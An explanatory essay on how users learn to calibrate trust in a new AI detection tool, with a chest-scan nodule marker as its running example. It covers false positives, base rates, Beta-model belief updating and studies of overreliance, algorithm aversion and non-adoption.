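# Learning how reliable a new AI tool is: trust, false positives and the example of MRI

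## What trust, reliability and false positives mean

Automated detection tools examine a case, such as a medical scan, computer code or aircraft engine readings, and flag signs of trouble. Some flags are wrong. People who have used a tool for years may know roughly how often that happens and which flags deserve attention, but new users have to find out. Ergonomics specialists have studied how well users' trust fits their machines since the 1980s, as Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues recount in *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026). Much of the vocabulary researchers now use to discuss trust in artificial intelligence (AI) comes from that work on autopilots and industrial controls.

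Suppose a hospital installs an AI tool that marks lung nodules, which are small rounded spots, on chest scans. On the first morning, it marks a spot in a patient with a persistent cough. The radiologist would have passed over it, and on a second look she can't tell whether it is a nodule or a blood vessel seen end-on. She can order a follow-up scan, which costs money and will worry the patient. She can also spend ten minutes checking the neighbouring images, or dismiss the mark. The right choice depends on how often the tool's marks are correct, which nobody in the department knows yet, and on how many healthy people have a similar spot.

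Her position is common. The medical-AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar said in 2025 that "radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," in the Radiological Society of North America's report *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*.

### Reliability, trust and reliance

Reliability is how often a tool's output is correct on the cases it is used for. It depends on both the tool and the setting, so the nodule tool may do well at the hospital where its makers tested it but worse at one with older scanners. Trust is a user's belief about how reliable the tool is. Reliance is whether the user follows, checks or ignores the output.

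In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, Lee and See argued for separating trust from reliance. They define trust broadly, as an attitude towards something that may or may not help a person reach a goal, and they treat that attitude as based on beliefs about the machine. They separate the two because an operator may trust a machine but still leave it off, when there is no time to engage it or engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also distrust a system and have no choice but to rely on it. Their review of 22 experiments also gives a reason to be wary of questionnaires. People can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them, and the score does not show whether they follow it when it is right.

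Calibrated trust is trust that matches the tool's reliability. Overtrust is more trust than that reliability warrants, and undertrust is less. More trust is not always better, so Beltrão and colleagues treat the answer "I trust it completely" on a standard trust questionnaire as a possible sign of overtrust.

Each piece of advice is right or wrong, and the user either follows it or does not. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured how often each combination occurs. They asked 240 people to each judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high, with recommendations from an AI model that was right on exactly 75% of the listings. The table shows each combination's share of the 3,840 decisions.

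| | User followed the advice | User overrode the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right (75%) | 54.2%: correct decision | 20.8%: good advice lost |
| Advice was wrong (25%) | 15.3%: error accepted | 9.7%: error caught |

Participants decided correctly in 63.9% of cases, the sum of the top left and bottom right cells. They would have scored 75% by following every recommendation. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, since they overrode 39% of the wrong recommendations and only 28% of the right ones. But because most recommendations were right, they still overrode more right ones than wrong ones, which lowered their score.

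Mishra and colleagues also varied how much information participants saw. One group saw only the recommendation, while another saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, each with a written explanation. The second group followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time against 67.8%) and caught wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%), though the difference in catching wrong advice could be due to chance. The fuller display seems to have made people more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. This raises the score when the AI model is right three times in four, but would lower it if the model were usually wrong.

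The table doesn't show whether the tool contributed anything, because a user who follows correct advice may have reached the same answer alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore uses a scheme that records the user's own judgement before the advice arrives, and counts only the cases where one of the two was right and the other wrong. The radiologist had passed over the spot, so a correct mark would count as a success if she changed her mind and as a failure if she did not. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports similar figures. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct help, and the AI misled them on 1.7% of the occasions when they had started out right.

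Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people use automation named the two kinds of failure misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped. Lee and See give examples of both. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In an example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Misuse often comes from automation bias, the habit of following a tool's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it.

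### Describing a detector's accuracy

One overall figure is not enough to describe a detection tool's reliability. If one scan in a thousand contains a nodule, a tool that never flagged anything would be correct 99.9% of the time but useless. Engineers and doctors therefore measure both sensitivity, the share of real cases that the tool flags, and specificity, the share of clear cases that it leaves unflagged.

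Sensitivity and specificity are measured on cases whose true state is already known. A radiologist with a flagged scan does not know the true state and wants to know whether the flag is right. She needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of the tool's flags that are correct. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the cases examined. The same nodule tool will have a higher positive predictive value in a clinic for heavy smokers than among healthy twenty-year-olds, even if its sensitivity and specificity do not change.

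A false positive is a flag on a case where the thing looked for is absent. When that thing is rare, false positives can easily outnumber correct flags. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* explains that a tool for an uncommon disease checks a great many people who do not have it, and each of them could set off a false alarm. The doctor then has to overrule most of the flags and still act on the occasional correct one. According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are the common cause of disuse, and they often happen because designers ignored the base rate when they traded false alarms against missed cases.

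A user may therefore need more than one level of trust in the same tool. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between a machine's functions. When a condition is rare and the tool is sensitive, the radiologist could be right to doubt any single flag and also to accept the result when the tool doesn't flag the next scan.

### The error rate and the baseline

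The radiologist has to learn both the tool's error rate and its baseline. The error rate is how often the tool marks a nodule where there is only a blood vessel, and how often it misses a nodule that is there. The baseline is what the tool shows in ordinary cases where nothing is wrong. A department can learn the error rate by following up the tool's marks, and a sample of the scans it left unmarked, to find out what was really there. Learning the baseline requires scanning healthy people, because the department's patients all came to the hospital with some complaint. Doctors used MRI of the spine routinely for years before anyone knew how common "abnormal" findings are in healthy people.

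Without a baseline, a user cannot make sense of an incidental finding, which is something real and correctly detected but unrelated to the problem under investigation. Suppose a tool marks a spot on the scan of a patient with a cough. If the spot is a harmless old scar and the cough comes from an infection, the tool has made no error. But as with a false positive, the spot does not explain the cough, and following it up will not help the patient. The radiologist cannot tell from the mark alone whether it is an incidental finding or a false positive.

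Programmers have the same difficulty with tools that check code for faults without running it. Engineers at Google count a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer who saw it took no positive action, whether or not the warning was technically correct. They found that developers react to a correct but unimportant warning just as they do to a wrong one, so a developer's reaction is a poor guide to whether the warning was wrong. Similarly, *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, a paper from Amazon, infers that when developers often ignore a rule, either the rule produces many false alarms or its findings are real but nobody can do anything useful with them.

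The remedies differ, as Google's own cases show. One checker written for the C++ language was also running on files in a different language, Objective-C, where its results were wrong, so the engineers corrected the software. Another check correctly warned developers who passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function, but developers misread the warning and complained every week that it was mistaken, until the team reworded the message. Google mostly does not show warnings about old faults in code that runs well, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Only the first problem called for a more accurate tool. In medicine, too, a better detector reduces false positives but does not reduce the number of harmless scars it finds, and a sharper scanner may well reveal more of them.

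Aviation regulators draw a similar but not identical distinction, based on what caused the alarm. *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on cockpit alarms, defines a false alert as one caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. A nuisance alert comes from a system that is working as designed, but is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances. A statistical detector such as the nodule tool will flag some cases without nodules even when nothing in it has broken, so some of its false positives would not be false alerts under the FAA's definition.

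Whether a given flag counts as an error also depends on what the tool is for. A mark on a harmless nodule is correct if the radiologist's tool looks for nodules, but a false positive if it looks for cancer. A tool can therefore have an excellent error rate on a task other than the one its users need it for. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* (Moynihan, Henry and Moons, 2014) makes this complaint about medical tests generally, arguing that evaluations usually measure how well a test separates presence of a disease from absence, not how well it finds the stages that matter to a patient.

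Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real abnormality that would never have harmed the person. According to *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, a 2025 review, doctors cannot distinguish it at diagnosis from disease that would later cause symptoms. This limits the idea of calibrated trust. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that calibration presupposes someone who can judge whether the output was correct, and that many real decisions have no such judge. They accept the idea for well-defined problems. Whether a spot on a scan is a nodule is well defined, because further tests can usually settle it, but what to do about the nodule in a particular patient is much less so.

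### What the learning period costs

The transition cost is what users, and the people who depend on them, lose because the users do not yet know a tool's reliability or the baseline. It includes acting on wrong flags, ignoring right ones, spending time on checks, disagreeing about what a flag means, and abandoning useful tools.

Acting on a wrong flag and ignoring a right one can cause very different amounts of harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) discusses community health workers in India who ask a chatbot medical questions. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, her supervisors and her peers, so the patient still gets the usual care. If she acts on an incorrect answer, she may give the wrong dose. The paper concludes that overreliance is the more serious failure in that setting. The argument is weaker for a tool meant to catch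 what people miss. If the tool flags a spot that is an early cancer and the radiologist dismisses it, the patient gets the usual care, which would have missed the cancer.

False positives do harm beyond the time spent checking them. According to the FAA, false and nuisance alerts distract a flight crew, add to its workload and make errors more likely, so an alert can do harm even when the crew correctly dismisses it. Disputes also take time. A chest physician may want a spot followed up after the radiologist has dismissed it, and neither can yet cite a known rate. Abandoning a tool is a loss only if the tool was worth having, as the controllers in the paper mills apparently were. Nobody lost anything when Google's engineers switched off a checker for web pages that was nearly always wrong and that most developers had already hidden.

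All of these losses should be measured against a user with the same tool and the same cases who already knows the tool's reliability and the baseline. Errors that this informed user would also make are not transition costs, because they remain after the learning is over. In the car-price experiment, a participant who knew that the AI model was right 75% of the time, and followed it every time, would still have been wrong about one car in four, so errors up to that rate don't count. The gap of 11 percentage points between the participants' actual score and 75% is more likely to be a transition cost, but Mishra and colleagues did not vary what people knew about the model's accuracy, and some participants might have kept overriding good advice after learning the figure. Similarly, a radiologist who knew the nodule tool well would still spend time examining some of its marks closely, so only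 the time spent on checking beyond that is a transition cost.

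## How confidence in a new tool starts and changes with use

A radiologist with a new tool for marking nodules does not know how many of its marks are correct, but she already has some opinion of it. She may have read an accuracy figure in the maker's brochure, heard a colleague praise the tool, or disliked the last software the hospital bought. That opinion affects whether she uses the tool and how much she learns from its marks.

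### What users believe before the first flag

*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) tracked people's trust as they worked with imperfect automation and found that it varied widely at the start. People with good earlier experience of vehicle automation tended to start with high trust. Others started with little trust, perhaps out of scepticism, and gained more gradually while the automation kept working well.

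Differences in how inclined people are to trust also last. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) measured participants' propensity to trust, then gave them 40 trials with automation at one of several levels of reliability. After the 40th trial, trust was higher among people who had worked with more reliable automation and among those who had been more inclined to trust in the first place.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examined how starting attitudes affect reliance among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Among participants, 46% agreed that AI is on balance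 more accurate than humans, and 43% thought it dangerous.

Participants learned about the adviser's quality only from a short description, which said either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in testing. The more favorable description made people only about 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch their answer after AI advice. The effect was larger among people whose general trust in AI was above the median. A maker's claims of careful testing may therefore have the least effect on the users who most need persuading, although a vague description is weaker evidence than a measured error rate.

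Self-confidence also matters. Participants first did five practice rounds with feedback. Those who got all five wrong later switched answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right.

To measure experience with AI, their main interest, Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one index. They predicted that reliance on AI would rise and then fall with experience. As predicted, the estimated chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20% for people at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they know. On their account, complete novices are wary of AI, people with some experience rely on it too much, and experienced people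 judge it better.

The curve alone does not establish this, because it measures reliance by counting every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. The people in the middle may have followed more good advice as well as more bad. Better evidence comes from the participants who had done badly in practice. Among them, the share of switches that replaced a wrong answer with a right one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI experience increased, so they were getting better at choosing which advice to take.

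*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up study, supports this finding. It gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets knew more about AI and paid more attention to what they read about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had a record of extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, compared with 11.7% and 11.4% for the public. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the estimated chance of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

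Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials, and conclude that training which reduces overreliance may not reduce undertrust. This is doubtful, because the 45% is a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, and only about half of those carried correct advice. Taken literally, it means that people rejected roughly nine correct recommendations in ten. The count seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice, so they had nothing to change. The difference in overreliance may come from the cadets' training, but it may also come from other differences between the groups. The cadets all attended an American military academy and took the test in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

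Many new users also expect a machine to be nearly perfect. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) found that people with little experience of an automated aid considered it trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless someone had explained why it might err.

### When people do not use a tool they wanted

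High expectations do not guarantee that people will use a tool. In a field experiment reported in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders, who represent people unable to pay for a lawyer, software that predicted the sentence a defendant would receive. The defenders could use the prediction to judge whether a prosecutor's offer was good. They had expressed strong interest beforehand, and the algorithm was more accurate than they were in a prediction quiz. Yet they used it so little that the researchers could not measure whether it affected sentences.

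Abrams and colleagues interviewed the lawyers to find out why. Many doubted that the benefit would be worth the effort of changing their working habits. Some distrusted the algorithm because it lacked information they had about the case. Across many cases, that extra information had not made the lawyers' predictions better than the algorithm's, but the objection is reasonable for an individual client, because a lawyer may know something decisive that the software does not. Ethical questions about the software's design further reduced trust.

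Expressing interest in a tool beforehand is easier than finding time to use it in a crowded day. Other public defenders describe similar obstacles. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study based on interviews with fourteen practitioners, lists cost, restrictive office norms, risks to client confidentiality and tools that were not good enough among the barriers to adopting AI. Of these, only the quality of the tools concerns reliability.

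In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) found that distrust played even less of a role among judges in Pennsylvania. In July 2020 the state introduced a tool that estimates how likely a convicted person is to be convicted again by adding up points for age, earlier convictions and similar facts. Of the 15 criminal court judges Pruss interviewed, only two regularly consulted it, and neither could recall a case in which it had changed what they did. Pruss approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in such tools than the rest, so use across the state may have been even lower. The state sentencing commission's data also showed no effect.

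Pruss traces the neglect to three organisational causes. The first was a long public dispute over the tool's fairness, which led the commission to remove its most controversial parts. Instead of a risk score, judges then saw the words "Additional Information" if the person was at low or high risk, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" was a suggestion to order a background report before sentencing. The second cause was local habit. Judges in each county already had settled views on when to order these reports, and nearly half of those interviewed did not find them useful. The third was poor communication. One judge had wondered whether the recommendation would arrive by email or as "a winter weather alert", and several did not know where on the sentencing form to look.

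About half of the judges worried that a formula would ignore the humanity of the person in front of them, and some suspected racial bias. But they usually expressed this distrust later in the interview, after saying that the tool was no help. Even judges who strongly supported other risk tools ignored this one. They would probably have ignored a more accurate tool too, because accuracy was not the judges' main complaint.

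Algorithms do influence some judges' decisions. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail hearings in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation may protect the judge from blame if the decision turns out badly. If so, these judges relied on the algorithm partly for a reason unrelated to its accuracy.

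Studies of trust can therefore mislead anyone who wants to know whether people will use a tool. They matter much more once people have started using it, because users see the tool succeed and fail and can revise their opinion of it.

### A model of learning from flags

Researchers often describe how a user revises her confidence in a tool with a Beta distribution, a curve that represents someone's belief about an unknown proportion. Here the proportion is the tool's positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct. Two numbers, α and β, determine the curve, and the user behaves as if she had already seen α correct flags and β incorrect ones. Her best estimate is the mean of the curve, α/(α+β), and a larger total α+β means that she holds the belief more firmly.

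Each correct flag adds 1 to α and each wrong flag adds 1 to β. This rule follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. If p is the true share of correct flags, the starting belief in each possible value of p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1). The probability of seeing s correct and f wrong flags in a given order is p^s × (1−p)^f. Multiplying the two adds s to the first exponent and f to the second, so the revised belief is again a Beta distribution, with parameters α+s and β+f.

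Two users try a tool whose flags are correct 60% of the time. The confident user starts at Beta(19,1), as if she had already seen 19 correct flags and one wrong one. The undecided user starts at Beta(1,1), under which every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Both see the same flags, of which 4 of the first 10 and 60 of the first 100 are correct.

| | Before use | After 10 flags, 4 correct | After 100 flags, 60 correct |
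|---|---|---|---|
| Confident user | Beta(19,1): 0.95 | Beta(23,7): 0.77 | Beta(79,41): 0.66 |
| Undecided user | Beta(1,1): 0.50 | Beta(5,7): 0.42 | Beta(61,41): 0.60 |

If 60% of the tool's flags are correct in the long run, about one user in six will still see four or fewer correct flags in the first ten. After a poor start of four correct flags out of ten, the confident user overtrusts the tool, and the undecided user undertrusts it by a similar amount.

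The confident user takes a long time to correct her estimate. If 60% of the flags she sees are correct, her estimate exceeds the true rate by 7/(20+n) after n flags. She needs 120 flags to come within five percentage points and 680 to come within one. A department that followed up five flags a week would need almost six months to reach 120. The undecided user's error shrinks much faster because she has almost no earlier belief to overcome.

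This assumes that both users keep using the tool. Suppose the undecided user stops as soon as her estimate falls below 0.5. The tool is worth keeping by her own standard, since 60% of its flags are correct. But only 4 of the first 10 are correct, so she stops by the ninth flag at the latest, with an estimate between 0.33 and 0.45. She then sees no more flags, so she never learns the true figure.

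An undecided user's estimate drops below 0.5, and she quits, as soon as she has seen more wrong flags than right ones. There is a 40% chance that the first flag is wrong and she quits at once. If the first flag is right, she quits only if the wrong flags later outnumber the right ones. Let h be the overall chance that she quits. After a right first flag, her lead of right flags over wrong ones must eventually fall by one, then by one more, and each fall has probability h. So h = 0.4 + 0.6h², which gives h = 2/3. Two-thirds of undecided users would eventually abandon a tool that they ought to keep, and 59% of all undecided users would do so by the tenth flag. If they waited until the tenth flag to judge the tool, only 17% would quit at that point.

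The same rule hardly affects the confident user. The wrong flags would have to outnumber the right ones by 19 before her estimate fell below 0.5, and the chance of that ever happening is about 1 in 2,200. Her overtrust leads to some wasted follow-up scans, but it also keeps her using the tool long enough to learn how good it is. Users who stop too soon keep their mistaken opinion, so a survey of everyone who had tried the tool would find many people who underrate it, even if each had reasoned correctly from the flags they saw.

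How firmly people hold their first opinion matters as much as how favourable it is. A user with a belief of Beta(1.9, 0.1) also starts at 0.95, but her belief has the weight of only two imagined flags. One wrong flag lowers her estimate to 0.63, while the confident user's falls only to 0.90. If she has the poor start, with only 4 of the first 10 flags correct, her estimate falls below 0.5 by the tenth flag, so she gives up too. A brochure or a general belief that computers do not make mistakes may well produce this kind of high but easily lost confidence.

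A radiologist can also stop learning how reliable a tool is while she keeps using it. If she dismisses a mark without a follow-up scan, she usually does not find out whether it was a nodule. Her tally therefore includes only the marks she takes seriously, which may be correct more often than the rest, and her estimate of the tool's reliability describes only those marks. When the condition is rare, most early flags may be wrong, which makes a discouraging start far more likely than in this example.

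### Whether failures count for more than successes

The simple model gives right and wrong flags equal weight. Since the first experiments on trust in machines, researchers have asked whether people do the same. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems*, had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which a pump sometimes failed. Operators' trust fell when a fault occurred and then recovered over several trials. Their trust at any moment depended on their earlier trust as well as on recent faults and the plant's performance. These findings are consistent with the model's assumption that each new observation adjusts an existing belief.

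Later researchers allowed the weights to differ. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) adds one weight to α after each success and a separate weight to β after each failure. It estimates both weights, and the starting α and β, for each participant from 100 trials with an automated threat detector. The more strongly someone reacts to failures, the larger their failure weight.

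Separate estimates are necessary because a sharp loss of trust after a failure does not by itself show that the user gives failures extra weight. For the confident user at Beta(19,1), if both outcomes have a weight of 1, a correct flag raises her estimate from 0.950 to 0.952, but a wrong flag lowers it to 0.905, a change 19 times as large. She expected success, so another success adds little information. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) derives the general condition. With equal weights, a failure moves trust more than a success does whenever α is greater than β, meaning trust is above 0.5. If failures have twice the weight, they move trust more once it is above roughly a third.

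This complicates the usual reading of many trust studies. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, participants typically lost trust drastically when they saw that the automation was imperfect. When it became reliable again, they regained some trust, but more slowly than they had first gained it. The sudden drop suggests that their initial confidence was high but weakly held, like Beta(1.9, 0.1). The model also predicts the slow recovery without giving failures extra weight, because a belief based on more observations changes less with each new one.

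Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, give a better reason to think that people treat a machine's failures differently from a person's. In their experiments, participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, either their own or someone else's. One task was to predict how well business school applicants would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the person. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, summarise the finding by saying that seeing errors can reduce later reliance.

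Surprise alone does not explain this result. The model's errors would disappoint a participant who expected it to be perfect, but she had also seen the person make worse ones. If she updated her beliefs about both in the same way, she should still have preferred the model. People may also hold machines to a higher standard. In the worked example, the expectation of perfection would then affect the point at which a user gives up, as well as her starting estimate. She may tolerate a colleague who is right 70% of the time but abandon software that is right 80% of the time.

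Trust also depends on which errors a tool makes. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, asked people to detect targets with the help of an automated aid. Some aids missed targets that were easy to see, and others missed only difficult ones. People who saw the easy misses trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, where they most needed help, so their performance suffered. In a second experiment, false alarms on easy trials had much the same effect as misses.

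The users seem to have reasoned that an aid which fails at something easy must be worse at something hard. That is a sensible inference about a human assistant, but it is less safe for a machine, because what is easy for a person may be hard for software, and vice versa. A nodule tool might mark a rib joint that any medical student would recognise as normal, yet still find faint nodules that the radiologist misses. A user who kept separate tallies for different kinds of mark would learn this in time, unlike one who kept a single tally and counted embarrassing errors several times over.

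In their own experiment, Kim and colleagues studied who gains and who loses trust when AI corrects a person. The 157 participants played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In half the versions, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid course choice. The adviser either worked alone, asked an AI assistant to check the plan, or had an AI assistant monitoring the conversation automatically. The mistake was always caught, and every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

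Participants who saw the adviser's error still rated the adviser lower on expertise, integrity and benevolence, and were less willing to consult that adviser again. Those who watched the AI assistant catch a mistake did not trust it significantly more than those who saw it with nothing to catch. Whether the assistant stepped in by itself or at the adviser's request also made no significant difference to trust in either of them, and further statistical tests moderately supported there being no difference.

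Kim and colleagues call the effect asymmetric, but they compared one party's failure with another's success, so their experiment does not show whether people weigh a single tool's failures more heavily than its successes. The AI assistant was never wrong, and each participant saw it at work only once. If people expected it to be right, one success would hardly have changed their estimate of its reliability, just as one correct flag adds only 0.002 to the confident user's estimate. The finding is still a concern for hospitals, because a patient who learns that the software caught something the radiologist missed may trust the radiologist less without trusting the software more.

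Outside the laboratory, many people report that a chatbot's errors did not change their trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, about chatbots' "hallucinations", which are plausible but false statements. Of the respondents, 49% said hallucinations had no effect on their trust, 20% described a slight loss and 31% a large one.

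Prior expectations may explain much of this spread. Most participants already knew that chatbots make things up, and some said they had been sceptical from the beginning. A user who expects errors has little reason to change her estimate when she sees one. Some of the people who lost the most trust had not known about hallucinations until they read an example in the survey itself. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure." Others trusted the chatbot completely when a mistake would not matter and much less when it would. They were probably varying how much they relied on the chatbot, since it is no more accurate on unimportant questions. Because Ryser and colleagues asked people to describe changes from memory, the percentages are a rough guide at best.

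Even if a failure affects trust more than a success does, the effect over months of use could be small, because a good tool succeeds far more often than it fails. Kalluri (2026) explored this with simulated people and robots in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*. Kalluri cites an earlier meta-analysis in which failures reduced trust about 1.5 times as much as successes raised it, and built a similar imbalance into the simulation. Over whole runs, however, the ratio was between 0.07 and 0.55, because the simulated people had many chances to regain their trust. The point about arithmetic is useful, but the simulation is a poor guide to human behaviour, because its highest level of trust was in an unreliable robot that completed only a third of its tasks.

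The results conflict less than they appear to. There is good evidence that a failure usually changes trust more than a success does, but most of the studies that found this would have found it even if people gave both the same weight. The best evidence that unequal treatment also plays a part comes from the experiments on algorithm aversion and on easy errors. Both suggest that users judge machines by standards better suited to people, or interpret a machine's errors as if a person had made them.

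### Early errors, late errors and changing reliability

In the Beta model, the order of events doesn't affect the final estimate. A user who sees ten wrong flags at the start of a hundred reaches the same estimate as one who sees ten at the end, provided that she keeps using the tool. Real people might give more weight to early errors, if first impressions stick, or to late ones, if memories fade.

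Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, built a model on the second idea. To decide whether to rely on the machine, a user in their model recalls similar past occasions, rather than consulting a running tally, and expects the outcome they suggest. Recent or often repeated occasions come to mind more easily. Each experience's contribution shrinks as a power of its age. With a typical setting, an experience four times as old contributes half as much.

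In an experiment used to test the model, people searched aerial images for a target and could choose between two kinds of help. An automated assistant pointed to the target immediately but was right only 70% of the time. A human commander was always right but took five seconds. The model predicted people's choices well, and its internal estimate of the assistant's reliability was close to people's own ratings. A user who learned this way would adapt more quickly than the confident user if a software update made the tool better or worse, but would also overreact to a short run of bad luck.

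Other experiments find that early errors have a lasting effect on trust. *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) measured people's trust throughout as they operated a robot whose reliability dropped at different times. Early drops reduced trust in a way that a questionnaire at the end did not detect. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust and the Impact of First Impressions with Intelligent Systems* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) kept an image classifier's overall accuracy the same but placed its errors either at the beginning or at the end. People who knew the subject trusted the classifier less throughout if they saw the errors first, but adjusted their trust as they went along if they saw good results first. Novices tended to rely on the classifier too much because they could not recognise its errors.

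An error can only reduce trust if the user notices it. This may explain the surprising result of an experiment by Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*. Participants judged which colour was more common in images made up of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49. They answered, saw an automated aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, in steps of ten points over six blocks of 50 trials. Participants rated their trust every ten trials.

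Trust stayed flat in both groups, with no significant difference between them at any stage. Yet halfway through, the aid had been right 60% of the time for one group and 90% for the other, and the totals became equal, at 75%, only at the end. If participants had been keeping a tally, the two groups' trust should have diverged widely. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback they needed. The images were so finely balanced that someone who disagreed with the aid could not easily tell whether they or the aid was wrong.

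Reliance changed differently from trust. Holland and colleagues measured reliance by how often people switched to the aid's answer when it contradicted their own. Switching tended to rise in the group whose aid improved and fall in the group whose aid got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was. Final accuracy also followed the aid's reliability. Holland and colleagues conclude that reliance can change independently of trust.

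A simpler possibility is that nobody learned anything about the aid. A participant might change her answer only when she felt unsure of it. An aid that is always right would contradict her only when she was wrong, and she probably felt unsure about many of those images. An aid that is right half the time would also contradict many correct answers she felt sure about. She would therefore switch less often when the poor aid contradicted her, even if her opinion of both aids was the same. Her final accuracy would also rise and fall with the aid's reliability, because she would accept some of its advice.

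The findings also differ from those of an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, which used the same range of reliability over 300 trials. In that experiment, according to Holland and colleagues, trust fell in both groups, even the one whose aid was improving. The main change in the newer experiment was that participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which may have affected how they judged it. Holland and colleagues also excluded 59 of their 139 participants, whose own answers were so close to guessing that they had probably not been paying attention.

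The evidence on how the order of errors affects confidence is limited and mixed. It also leaves out what may be the most important effect of early errors, which is that people can stop using the tool. In most of these experiments, participants had to finish the task, so those who saw errors first also saw the later successes. A radiologist or a public defender who gives up on a tool after a bad first week may never see those successes.

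## Why most early alarms are false, and what that does to users

When a tool looks for something rare, most of its flags are likely to be wrong, so even a good tool is likely to have a bad first week.

### How the base rate changes the share of correct flags

This formula gives the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

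The first product is the share of all cases that are real and flagged. The second, (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate), is the share that are clear but flagged.

Suppose the nodule tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 1% of the hospital's scans contain a nodule. Among 10,000 scans, 100 contain a nodule, and the tool flags 90 of them. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 clear scans, or 990, so only 90 of its 1,080 flags (about 8%) are correct. The maker may have tested the tool on a set of scans in which half contained nodules, because finding 100 scans with nodules at the hospital's rate would take 10,000 scans. In that test, 90% of the flags would be correct.

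| Per 10,000 scans | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, half with nodules | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| Hospital, 1% with nodules | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Hospital, sensitivity raised to 100% | 100 | 990 | 9% |
| Hospital, specificity raised to 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% |

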